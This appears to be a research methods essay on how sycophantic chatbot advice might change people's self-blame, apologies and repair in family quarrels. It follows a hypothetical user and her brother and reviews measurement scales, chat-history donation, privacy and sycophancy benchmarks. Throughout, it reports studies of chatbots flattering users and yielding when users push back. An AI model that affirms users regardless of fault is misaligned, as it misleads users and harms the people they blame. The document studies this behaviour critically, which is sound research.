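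Longer studies suggest that such preferences can grow with use. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a person about personal issues fell by 10.3%, and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had used the warmer chatbots for a month were more interested in future AI companionship. In a separate trial, they found that a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The effect could build up with repetition, or it could be short-lived, since people in the month-long trial had talked to the chatbot much more recently when they answered.

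In Kirk and colleagues' study, about 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot, measured by how sad they felt when conversations ended, while finding it less likeable and engaging. So Hanna could tire of the praise and still open the app every Sunday.

All of these studies measured stated preferences, not actual use. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot covertly argued with them said they were less inclined to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as other participants. The researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, which may have hidden a difference. To test whether affirmation increases use, researchers would have to count how often people return to the chatbot once they are no longer paid to use it.

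The way companies train chatbots creates a slower feedback loop. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train their models to satisfy users in the moment. Because people rate affirming replies more highly, this training may make later models more affirming, raising b with each version. Kirk and colleagues add that ratings from single conversations overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after weeks of use. A company that relied on longer-term ratings might therefore build a less flattering chatbot. Either way, Hanna's chatbot may behave differently in June than it did in January.

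### Friends, partners and the person on the other side

Hanna's memory and the people around her both affect how much of the shift she keeps. Suppose that each week she would keep 90% of it if left alone, but her husband talks her out of half of what remains. Her r is then 0.45, and with b = 0.10 the shift levels off at 0.18 instead of 1.0. If she stops telling him about the quarrels, r returns to 0.9, so losing one honest listener could matter more than a large change in how much the chatbot flatters her.

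Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect in this direction after a single conversation. In an experiment with 592 people, those who discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough than those who used a neutral one (d = 0.26). They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). Over three weeks, however, the sycophantic chatbot did not detectably reduce the time people spent with others. This is only partly reassuring, because Hanna could spend just as much time with her husband without ever mentioning Paul.

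Paul's reaction can make Hanna blame him less or more. If she doesn't apologise, he may tell her plainly how the missed appointment affected him, and she may reconsider. Or he may stop answering her calls, which gives her a real reason to blame him. Her blame would then keep growing even if the chatbot's direct effect faded within days, because the quarrels would be getting worse.

A trial with married couples suggests that a small change in how people think about conflict can build up over a year. *A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel et al., 2013) surveyed 120 couples every four months for two years. In the second year, half of the couples also completed three seven-minute writing exercises, four months apart. They described their most significant recent disagreement from the perspective of a neutral third party who wanted the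 best for everyone, and planned how to take that perspective in future arguments. They received e-mail reminders between exercises.

The first exercise had no detectable immediate effect on marital quality, a measure that combined standardised scores for satisfaction, love, trust and similar ratings. But marital quality stopped declining among couples who did the exercises, while it kept declining in the control group. The estimates imply that the gap between the groups had grown by about 0.13 points by the end of the year. Researchers who tested people only right after the first exercise would have found no effect.

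The simple model cannot produce this pattern, because if b is zero, no effect builds up. The exercise probably worked by changing how later arguments went. Over the year, couples who practised the neutral view became less angry about their conflicts, and Finkel et al. found some evidence that this explained the difference in marital quality. A calmer reply from one spouse may also have led to a calmer answer from the other, but the researchers did not observe the arguments.

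Advice that leads people away from the neutral view might have the opposite effect, but the researchers didn't test this. The couples in the trial practised a new habit, whereas Hanna only reads replies that agree with her. Both spouses also took part, while Paul doesn't know that Hanna is discussing him with a chatbot. The researchers measured marital quality rather than blame or apologies. Their last survey came only four months after the final exercise, too soon to tell whether the benefit would last without more exercises.

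## How can blame, apology and repair be measured again and again?

No existing scale covers blame, apology and repair together, so a study lasting months would have to combine several measures. The most useful are short questions about each new quarrel, a record of offences as well as apologies, and the other person's account of what happened. Psychologists also have scales for guilt and willingness to apologise, but most measure lasting tendencies, which a few months of advice may barely change.

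### Lasting tendencies and passing feelings

Psychologists distinguish a *trait*, a lasting tendency such as being quick to apologise, from a *state*, such as how guilty someone feels tonight about missing an appointment. A trait scale might miss a change that builds up over several months. A state measure can pick it up, but its scores also change with every new quarrel.

McCullough and Hoyt (2002), in *Transgression-Related Motivational Dispositions*, estimated how much people's reactions vary from one offence to the next. They used the TRIM inventory, a questionnaire about what people want to do after someone has hurt them. People rate statements such as "I'll make him/her pay" (revenge) and "I withdraw from him/her" (avoidance) from 1 to 5. McCullough and Hoyt added statements about goodwill and had each student answer for several offences. Stable differences between people explained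 only 22% to 44% of the variation in their answers. The rest reflected the offence, the relationship and other factors, including chance.

An average over several offences is a better guide to the person. If stable differences explain a share s of the variation in single answers, the reliability of an average over k offences, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

reliability = k × s / (1 + (k − 1) × s)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common benchmark, a researcher would need 5 offences per person if s is 0.44 and 14 if s is 0.22. If blame varies as much as these motives do and Hanna has one quarrel a week, measuring her starting point would take one to three months, and measuring her end point would take as long again. Comparisons between large groups need fewer quarrels per person, because much of the variation averages out across people.

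The TRIM inventory suits repeated use. When people answered twice about the same offence, eight weeks apart, their answers correlated at only about 0.50, so many people's scores had changed relative to other people's. People answer the statements within each part consistently, which suggests that much of this change was real. But the statements are written for the injured party. The inventory could track Hanna's anger at Paul for shouting, or Paul's anger at her for forgetting, but not Hanna's guilt.

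In *Personality correlates of dispositional forgiveness*, psychologists asked similar questions of people who imagined themselves as the offender. These people wanted revenge on themselves more than people who imagined being the victim wanted revenge on the offender. Such questions could identify participants whose self-blame has turned into self-punishment and who might find affirming advice a relief.

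### Blame for a particular quarrel

The simplest way to measure how Hanna assigns blame is to ask her to divide 100 points among herself, Paul and circumstances. This takes less than a minute and concerns a single event, so she can do it after every quarrel.

But because the points must add up to 100, one person's share can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with that person. If Hanna learns that Paul had known about the new date and said nothing, she will give him more points and herself fewer, even if she thinks as badly of her own lapse as before. The points also don't show how much was at stake. Giving someone 60 points for a forgotten birthday card is a milder judgement than giving them 60 for a missed hospital appointment. Researchers can deal with both problems by also asking Hanna how wrong her own behaviour was and how serious the consequences were.

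The points also don't show why Hanna blames Paul. She might think he shouted because he had lost half a day's work, or because he is a bully. *Negative internal causal attributions of a specific offense and forgiveness* (2015) introduced the Transgression Attribution Questionnaire, which measures how far people attribute a specific offence to something bad in the offender. People with higher scores felt less empathy and forgave less. Four studies gave initial evidence that the scores are fairly stable over time. If a chatbot described Paul as controlling, Hanna's score might rise even if she still gave him the same share of the 100 points.

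A researcher could ask Hanna in June about the missed appointment, to see whether a changed judgement lasts, and about a new quarrel, to see whether it carries over. But she might remember what she said about the appointment in January and repeat it.

### How decent people think they are

The closest existing measure for judgements of character is a nine-item scale that *The Moral Self-Image Scale* (Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel, 2015) introduced to track changes. People compare themselves with the person they want to be on traits such as caring, fair and honest, from 1 (much less) to 9 (much more).

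To test whether scores change, the researchers had students complete the scale at least 15 hours before a laboratory visit and again during it. In an experiment with 107 students, scores fell by 0.21 points among those who wrote about harming someone, rose by 0.11 among those who wrote about helping someone, and hardly changed among those who wrote about a trip to the grocery store. In another experiment, students received made-up feedback on their morality. Scores rose by 0.11 points among those told that they had met their own moral ideal and fell by 0.18 among those told that they were well short of it. The positive feedback is similar to what a sycophantic AI offers, and its effect was small.

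Even in the grocery group, individual changes in score had a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so a half-point rise in Hanna's score would mean little. With that much variation, a study would need about 475 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points between the groups' average changes.

Jordan and colleagues did not tell people to rate themselves as they felt "right now", so some may have described how they see themselves in general. They suggest trying the "right now" wording, which might make the scale more sensitive. In a study of lasting change, that sensitivity could be a drawback because the scores would also reflect more of the day's mood. Asking once a month, on a day without a chatbot conversation, would be a reasonable compromise.

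A better self-image could also make people less inclined to put things right. In an experiment by Cornelissen and colleagues, cited by Jordan and colleagues, people who had recalled helping someone then cheated more than people who had recalled harming someone. Differences in moral self-image explained the effect. If this also happens in quarrels, Hanna might feel more decent and do less for Paul.

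### Proneness to guilt and willingness to apologise

In *Guilt and Shame Proneness Scale (GASP)*, Cohen, Wolf and colleagues (2011) measure these traits with 16 imagined situations. One begins, "You reveal a friend's secret, though your friend never finds out." People rate from 1 to 7 how likely this would be to make them try harder to keep secrets in future. The scale's four parts measure feeling bad about what one did, wanting to put it right, feeling like a bad person, and withdrawing from others.

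Researchers could use the scale at the start of a study to test whether advice affects guilt-prone people differently. It is less suitable as a weekly outcome measure because people would soon memorize the 16 situations, and a recent quarrel would have little effect on their answers about what they would probably do in an imagined case.

The part on repair is also narrower than its name suggests. Its four items are about attending school more responsibly, keeping secrets, thinking before speaking and being more considerate. None covers apologising or making up for the harm, so Hanna could stop apologising to Paul without her score changing. Answers to the four items may also not agree well with one another. *Differential associations between childhood maltreatment types and borderline personality disorder* reports an internal consistency of 0.54 in its sample, where 1 would mean perfect agreement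 and researchers usually want at least 0.7. That much noise would make small changes hard to detect.

The psychologist Andrew Howell and colleagues created the Proclivity to Apologize Measure to assess how willing people are to apologise. Scientific American's *Why Some People Say "Sorry" Before Others* gives a sample statement: "My continued anger often gets in the way of me apologizing." People who agree more with such statements score as less willing.

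Scores on this scale only weakly predict whether people apologise. In *Development of Japanese Measures of Reconciliatory Tendencies* (Ohtsubo, Yamaura and Yagi, 2015), 190 students recalled a recent occasion when they had made someone angry and reported whether they had apologised. The correlation between apologising and scores on a Japanese version of the scale was 0.19. The seriousness of the offence was more strongly related to apologising. A single occasion is a poor test of a trait, for the reason McCullough and Hoyt give, so the correlation might be higher over twenty quarrels. But the scale can't replace a record of what people did.

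One of the eight statements in the version by Ohtsubo and colleagues describes acting as if a wrong was not so bad instead of apologising for it, which flattering advice might encourage. A researcher could reword the statement to refer to the latest quarrel, but would have to test the new wording before relying on it.

### Counting apologies

A 2010 diary study by Karina Schumann and Michael Ross showed how a count of apologies can mislead. Each night for 12 nights, 33 women and 33 men at the University of Waterloo in Canada described up to three occasions that day when they had apologised or done something that "might have deserved an apology". According to *Offenses and apologies*, a linguist's account of the study on Language Log, the women reported 217 apologies and the men 158. But the women also reported committing more offences, 267 against the men's 196, so both groups had apologised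 for about the same share of their offences (81.3% and 80.6%).

Schumann and Ross concluded that women apologised more because they had a lower threshold for seeing an act as offensive. In *When and Why Women Apologize More than Men*, Schumann (2011) reported a later diary study with couples, in which women and men again apologised for a similar share of the offences they reported. A diary alone can't rule out that the women in the first study also spent more time with other people or remembered more of each day.

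The same problem arises when one person changes over time. Suppose Hanna notices 10 offences of her own in January and apologises for 5, then notices 6 in June and apologises for 3. Her apologies have fallen by 40%, but she still apologises for half of the offences she notices. She may be noticing fewer offences because she treats people better, or because the chatbot has convinced her that some things she does are not offences.

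| | January | June, if she behaves better | June, if she notices less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences Hanna notices | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Apologies | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of noticed offences | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Offences she commits | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Share of all offences | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Hanna's diary would look the same in both versions of June. Recording perceived offences keeps a researcher from treating every fall in apologies as unwillingness to apologise, but it doesn't reveal which version is true. The researcher could learn a little more by asking Hanna to report anything that upset or inconvenienced someone, whether or not she thought the person had reason to be upset. She might then list an incident that she would leave out if she had to decide whether it deserved an apology.

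The content of an apology matters too. Schumann and Ross asked for the exact words, and two coders checked them for eight elements, including remorse, an admission of wrongdoing and an offer of repair. The coders agreed closely. Researchers could use this method to distinguish "I'm sorry you were upset" from an apology in which Hanna admits that she forgot. But Hanna could paste in a chatbot's message that contains all eight elements without having thought about any of them, so researchers should also ask who wrote the apology.

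Researchers need a separate list for measuring repair behaviour. *Victim's Perspective of Forgiveness Seeking Behaviors After Transgressions* proposes four kinds: apologies, restorative action, relational caring and diverting strategies. Taking over hospital trips would count as restorative action, and ringing Paul to ask how he is as relational caring.

Asking people what they intend to do may change what they do. For this reason, Piazza and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Self-report scale for differentiating state experiences of guilt and shame*, advise researchers who study actual behaviour to leave out the scale's questions about intended actions. A weekly survey would prompt Hanna 26 times to consider whether she should apologise, and she might eventually apologise because of the survey. Researchers could ask only a random half of the participants the intention questions and check whether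 that half repairs more conflicts.

### Asking the other person

People give different accounts of the same kinds of event depending on their part in them. The students in the 2010 diary study reported apologising for 375 of the 463 offences they had committed (81%), but receiving apologies for only 253 of the 406 they had suffered (62%). These were mostly different incidents involving different people, and some offenders may never have known that they had hurt someone, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misremembered. But we would expect such a gap if people overlook some of their own offences, or count as an apology something the other person didn't hear as one.

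For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues collected people's stories about being angered and about angering someone else. People tended to describe their own offenses as understandable and the incident as closed, but when they were the victim, they tended to describe the act as arbitrary or senseless and as part of a longer history with lasting harm. The researchers suggest that victims may hold back their anger through several provocations, then respond to all of them at once, while the offender sees only the last one and thinks the response excessive. If Paul had covered for Hanna four times before the missed appointment, his shouting would make more sense than it does in her account.

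A researcher who surveys only Hanna gets the offender's version, just as the chatbot does. Paul could report offences she hasn't noticed and confirm whether an apology reached him. When both report on the same week, the researcher can separate the apologies both mention from those only Hanna or only Paul mentions. A growing number that only Hanna mentions would suggest that her idea of an apology had changed, or that she was telling the researcher what sounded good.

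Researchers can ask the other party for reports, at least in couples. In-Mind's *Why it takes more than the occasional ‘sorry’* describes a survey in which Schumann and two colleagues asked 300 people in committed relationships how often their partners apologised and how good the apologies were. For a study of change, it would be better to ask about a particular week than about what a partner typically does.

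Paul can report what Hanna did more reliably than what she felt. In five studies reported by Adams in *Impediments to forgiveness*, victims underestimated how much the people who had wronged them wanted forgiveness. Researchers should therefore ask Paul whether Hanna rang, what she said and whether she took over the next hospital trip, but ask Hanna herself about remorse.

If researchers asked Hanna's brother for his account too, he would learn that she is taking part in a study of their quarrels, which could change how both of them behave. He might refuse, and people are probably most likely to refuse after the worst quarrels. Researchers would also have to keep each sibling's answers from the other. In a workable design, they might ask the other person in every conflict for an account without requiring one, then compare the conflicts with and without a second account.

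### When people change the standard they use

Suppose that in January Hanna rates herself 3 for fairness on the Moral Self-Image Scale because she thinks a fair sister would do half the driving, and she does much less. By June, the chatbot has told her many times that she already does enough. She knows she drives no more than before, but she no longer thinks fairness requires half, so she rates herself 5. Researchers call this a *response shift*, in which a rating changes meaning because the person now uses a different standard.

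If the advice makes people stricter or more lenient when they rate themselves, random assignment won't remove the problem. The shift will appear as a difference between the groups and look like a change in how people see themselves. A shift caused by filling in questionnaires for months will cancel out, because it affects all groups alike.

The simplest check is to ask about the standard separately, for example how much of the driving a fair sister should do. Researchers can also ask people in June to rate themselves as they are now and, by the same standard, as they were in January. If Hanna now gives her January self a 5 too, the apparent rise came from a change in her standard. If she still gives it a 3, she believes she has become fairer. This second check relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember their earlier selves as worse than they were.

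Short stories about strangers avoid that difficulty. Every month, participants could judge someone who forgets a promise to a relative, with the details changed so that they don't recognise the story. If Hanna becomes more lenient towards strangers as well as herself, her general standard has probably shifted. If she becomes more lenient only towards herself, she may have started making exceptions for herself. *The Moralizing Effect* used a similar contrast, presenting people with situations in which the person responsible was either "you" or someone called Sam. The stories can only serve as a fixed reference if people understand them the same way each time. Hanna may also find it easier to be strict with a stranger whose father she has never met.

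With enough participants, researchers can also test whether the items on a scale still relate to one another as they did at the start. If people come to think of honesty as saying whatever they feel, their ratings for honesty may stop rising and falling with their ratings for kindness.

Researchers should report a response shift as a finding, as well as treating it as a measurement error. If months of advice lead people to think they owe their relatives less, that may matter more than any change in how they judge a single quarrel.

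### Whether people blame themselves too much or too little

An average level of self-blame can't show whether advice has helped or harmed. Suppose a panel of outsiders reads both sides of a quarrel and decides how many of the 100 blame points each person deserves. Hanna and another participant, Miriam, each give themselves 20 fewer points after months of affirming advice.

| | Panel's figure | Self-blame before | Self-blame after | Error before | Error after |
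|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 55 | 60 | 40 | 5 too high | 15 too low |
| Miriam | 50 | 80 | 60 | 30 too high | 10 too high |

Researchers who measured only the level of self-blame would find the same effect for both women. Judged against the panel, Hanna has become less accurate and Miriam more accurate. The average size of their errors has fallen from 17.5 points to 12.5, so averaging their accuracy would also hide the harm to Hanna. Researchers would have to report results separately for people who began with too much self-blame and people who began with too little.

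It would also be useful to know whether people still blame themselves more when they are more at fault. Suppose the panel gives Hanna 20, 40, 60 and 80 points for four quarrels in January, and she gives herself 30, 45, 65 and 80. In June, for four quarrels with the same panel figures, she gives herself 35, 35, 40 and 40. For every 10 points the panel adds, her own figure rises on average by 8.5 points in January but by only 1 in June. Because a sycophantic AI affirms people whether or not they deserve it, a weaker link between fault and self-blame may be the most characteristic sign of its influence. Another advantage of this measure is that the result stays the same if the panel is 10 points too harsh in every quarrel.

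It is hard to find a standard for judging whether someone's self-blame is accurate. Paul knows more than any outsider, but he is the injured party. Readers of a forum have no stake in the quarrel but hear only one side. A panel that reads both sides still depends on what each person chooses to write, and the advice may change that too. If Hanna has stopped mentioning her promise by June, the panel will find her less at fault, and her low self-blame will look accurate. To prevent this, researchers could ask her fixed questions about the facts, such as whether she had promised to do something, before she talks to the chatbot.

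Panel members will also disagree about what adult siblings owe each other, and more facts won't always settle it. In Live Science's *Study Reveals Why Women Apologize So Much*, Schumann said that neither men nor women are wrong when they disagree about whether an offence has occurred. Researchers could therefore treat the panel's answers as a range. If five members give Hanna between 45 and 70 points of blame, the 60 she gave herself in January is defensible, and the 40 she gave herself in June is more lenient than any of theirs. If their answers run from 10 to 90, researchers can still use the quarrel to track how her self-blame changes, but not to judge whether she is right.

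## How can researchers record the advice people actually received?

The best record of the advice people received is the text of their conversations, scored for how much the replies took the participant's side. Researchers can get this text from participants, collect it through their own chatbot, or obtain it from the company behind a commercial one. Each option has a different bias, and most reveal information about people who never agreed to take part, such as Hanna's brother.

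### Why minutes of use are a poor measure

Time spent with a chatbot is easy to record, but it is only loosely related to *exposure*. Exposure is the advice a person received, including how often they received it, what it was about, and how affirming it was. Suppose Hanna and Miriam each use a chatbot for five hours a week. Hanna's chatbot tells her every Sunday that Paul is being unreasonable. Miriam has asked hers to point out where she went wrong in a long argument with her sister. If Hanna comes to blame herself less and Miriam comes to blame herself more, researchers who analyzed only minutes of use would find no effect.

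In an experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, the effect on loneliness also did not depend on how much time they had been spending with AI each day (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The effect was larger among people who had had their accounts longer. Participants estimated their own daily time, so poor estimates may have hidden a relationship.

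### What participants remember

The cheapest alternative is to ask people what the chatbot told them. Yu and Rau's six statements for measuring perceived sycophancy, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective," would suit a weekly survey. This method also intrudes least on the privacy of participants and their relatives, because researchers never see the conversations.

People may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If Hanna is convinced that Paul was in the wrong, a chatbot that agrees with her will seem accurate. The people most influenced by the advice may therefore recall it worst.

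People also misjudge how much they use chatbots, as researchers found earlier with social media. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for the full two weeks reported using it much less than the control group did, but ChatGPT's records showed no detectable difference. Only 326 of the 442 survey respondents shared their records, so the two results don't cover exactly the same people.

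### Donated chat histories

Participants can also download their past conversations and give researchers a copy. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who requested their ChatGPT data under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Participants received $5 for their conversations and more for other files. They supplied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, with the time of each message and the model that answered it.

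Most of these people didn't know when they typed that a researcher would read their words. Karnam and colleagues compared the donated histories with WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users knew would be shared. Even WildChat's most active users averaged only 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6 in the donated histories. The services differ in other ways, but people may well say less when they expect others to read it. A six-month study that announced the donation at the start would lose some of this advantage. If it asked only at the end, Hanna might already have deleted the conversations that embarrassed her.

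People who donate their chat histories differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a study of the companion service Character.AI, obtained histories from 237 people. Single people, long-standing users and people who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people who used the chatbot more intensively or had higher well-being were less likely to. The researchers adjusted their results with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct for the missing histories. This correction would fail if the model left out an important reason for not donating, such as a bitter quarrel that the survey hadn't captured.

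High donation rates elsewhere may not carry over to conversations about family quarrels. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss experiment with 205 people, 91.7% agreed to donate their conversations with a study chatbot, probably in part because many did not regard their anonymised questions as personal. Some participants also got a dashboard for setting terms. It didn't make them more willing to donate, but they used it to limit how researchers could use the data and how long they could keep it. Hanna might likewise let researchers score her Sunday conversations on condition that they then delete the text.

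Chat histories can reveal personal details even after names are removed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a language model had flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model could still infer people's country and gender from the remaining messages, with F1 scores of 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. (F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) Zaman and Garimella recommend keeping such data in controlled facilities and requiring researchers to sign agreements not to identify anyone.

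Redaction can also remove details that a study of blame needs. In the donated histories behind *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), software replaced names with generic labels such as "PERSON". If Hanna's husband, her father and Paul all became "PERSON", a researcher could no longer tell whom she was blaming. Giving each person a consistent false name would solve this, but would also make the family easier to recognise.

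### The people described in the chats

Hanna can agree to donate her own words, but those words describe Paul's temper, his job and their father's illness. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how AI assistants affect people besides their main user. It uses the term "non-user" for someone in Paul's position, who doesn't operate the assistant but whose information it processes. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, information about family and friends was the second most common kind of personal data, just behind locations.

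Paul's case is harder than a donor's, because he can't redact a conversation he doesn't know about. Even if the file changed his name, anyone close to the family would recognise the brother who left work to take his father to hospital. The donated copy could also end up in court. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that courts can subpoena chatbot conversations, which lack the confidentiality protections of clinical care. If Hanna and Paul later fought over their father's estate, a lawyer could also look for evidence in the donated history.

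Researchers could reduce the risk by having software score the conversations on Hanna's own computer and send back only the scores. But then nobody could check the scoring or redo it with a better measure later. A compromise would be to keep the text for a fixed period, as Karnam and colleagues are doing. They will delete their data within three years of the project's end.

### A chatbot built for the study

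Researchers who run their own chatbot can record every word and decide how affirming the chatbot is. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, each participant held 12 conversations. The team tested the chatbots in advance and had a language model grade a sample of the conversations. An analysis of the transcripts found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less concerned with other people's interests than the other chatbots' advice.

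Participants know from the start that researchers may read what they write, so they can leave out names, but they may also leave out whatever makes them look bad. Hanna could also use ChatGPT alongside the study's chatbot, so researchers would still have to ask about other chatbots.

The study's chatbot may also differ from the one people use at home. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and their chatbot retained nothing between conversations. The comparison between styles is still valid because all the chatbots ran on the same model. But the effect could be larger or smaller with a newer model that retains what Hanna said about Paul in March.

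### Analysis by the company

Only the companies can study representative samples of their users' conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort ChatGPT messages by topic. The HBS AI Institute quotes them as saying, "No member of the research team ever saw the content of user messages." Anthropic used a similar tool on a random sample of a million Claude conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

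This avoids the bias of donation, and no new copy of the text leaves the company. But a company can do it without asking each user, let alone the people they describe. The company also chooses what to measure and publish, and has an interest in how its product looks. Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader. It acknowledges that transcripts can't show what people did after the advice, and suggests interviewing users afterwards. For a study lasting months, a company could score the conversations of people who had consented and give only the scores to researchers, who would match them with survey answers about blame and apologies.

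### Turning a transcript into a number

To score Hanna's chats, a language model or a trained reader first picks out the conversations about a conflict, then labels each reply according to whether it affirms what she did. People check a sample of the labels. Researchers can then calculate the *action endorsement rate*, the measure that Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*:

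action endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + replies that explicitly do not affirm)

The affirmation rate excludes replies that neither affirm nor disapprove of what the user did. If 9 of 20 replies affirm what Hanna did, 3 disapprove and 8 do neither, her rate is 9/12, or 75%, although fewer than half of the 20 replies affirmed her. It therefore makes sense to also report how many replies were excluded.

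Cheng and colleagues calculated this rate for 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure could be read as a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, for example, human replies had a rate of 39% and the models' rate was "48% higher", which could mean 58% or 87%. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests about 87%. But for the typical model, the rate covers fewer than a third of the replies, because only 885 of the 3,027 either affirmed or explicitly declined to affirm the user's action.

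The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which readers had found the writer in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of these cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers had selected posts with that verdict.

A chatbot that condemned every writer would get a perfect score on this test. To find out whether a model can tell the cases apart, researchers would have to add posts in which readers sided with the writer and compare the two rates. The readers' verdicts are also questionable, because readers hear only one side and people who choose to spend time judging strangers may have unusual standards. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's norms may be unrepresentative, though their result held when they used paid online raters instead. Reddit verdicts are good enough for comparing models on the same posts, but they are weaker evidence that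 a particular piece of advice was wrong. Nobody has voted on Hanna's own quarrels, so researchers would need the independent panel described earlier to decide which affirmations she deserved.

Labelling errors make people's exposure look more alike than it is. When Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label conversations for topic, personal data and other features, its labels matched the human ones about 77% of the time. Suppose a grader of sycophancy correctly labels 77% of sycophantic conversations and 77% of fair ones. If 10% of Miriam's conversations and 50% of Hanna's are sycophantic, the grader will label 28% of Miriam's and 50% of Hanna's as sycophantic, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 22.

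### Separating empathy from agreement

Hanna's chatbot acknowledges her situation when it tells her that she has a lot to deal with, but it takes her side when it tells her that Paul had no right to raise his voice. A single score for affirmation can mix the two up. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIGS* that some earlier tests count warmth as a failure, which could push developers towards cold chatbots.

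Their benchmark gives each conversation one score for sycophancy and one for empathy, each from 1 (a pass) to 4 (a failure that is central to the reply or persists). The sycophancy score covers seven rules, such as not changing position merely because the user insists and keeping blame in proportion to the evidence. The three empathy rules are to acknowledge what the user shared, describe it accurately, and leave personal decisions to the user. The reply "That sounds exhausting, but you had promised to take him" could pass on both scores, while "You did nothing wrong" could fail on both because it flatters Hanna and ignores how tired she is.

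Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses the chatbot over five messages. The eight models they tested tended either to give in or, when told to put accuracy first, to reply coldly. The researchers chose scenarios that were likely to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often real users receive such replies. Researchers could still apply the scoring to donated conversations to examine whether Hanna's self-blame falls after sympathy alone or only after the chatbot takes her side.

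Yu and Rau's five-level scale, which runs from critical to hyper-sycophantic replies, captures degrees of agreement that a yes-or-no label misses. Language models put the levels in the same order as people did, but their scores were not quite comparable, so a 4 from a person may not equal a 4 from a model. Researchers should also use the same version of the grading model throughout, or rescore everything at the end, because switching to a stricter version would make the chatbot seem less flattering even if its replies hadn't changed.

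### How much affirming advice people get

Conversations about relationships make up a small part of chatbot use, though the estimates count different things:

| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages on relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Participants' conversations on relationships or personal reflection | 3.2% |
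| Anthropic | Claude conversations seeking guidance on relationships | about 0.7% |

The last figure combines two findings, that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations and that 12% of those conversations concerned relationships. None of these figures measures the share of people who get such advice. Someone who sends 100 messages a week, two of them about quarrels with her brother, is close to the 1.9% figure and still gets advice on those quarrels every week.

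Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because people ask about relationships far more often than about spirituality, relationships accounted for the most sycophantic conversations. Users also pushed back more on this topic (in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere), and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users therefore partly influence how much sycophancy they receive. If Hanna is already sure that she is right, she may argue until the chatbot agrees, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that its agreement made her sure.

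If 25% of her conversations were sycophantic, Hanna would have six or seven sycophantic conversations in 26 Sundays. In the earlier model of repeated advice, with an effect of 0.10 per sycophantic conversation and 90% of the shift kept each week, her shift would level off at around 0.25 standard deviations instead of 1.0.

Averaging over people who never discuss their quarrels with the AI dilutes the effect further. If one participant in ten discusses them, and the advice changes those participants' self-blame by a d of 0.2, the average effect across all participants is 0.02. An experiment needs about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, and about 39,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting 0.02. Any study that recruits ordinary users without screening them faces this dilution. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a fifth of participants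 had never used AI for social purposes.

Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by giving people topics that involved something possibly unwise they had done or were considering, such as refusing to help someone. This makes an effect easier to find, but it measures the effect of having such conversations more often than most people do. A study of ordinary use could recruit people who already discuss their conflicts with a chatbot, then report the effect on them separately from the much smaller effect on users as a whole.

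### When the chatbot changes during the study

Over six months, Hanna may talk to several models under the same product name. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, in a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. If Hanna's chatbot changed this way in April, she would get sycophantic advice less often even if she kept writing the same things every Sunday.

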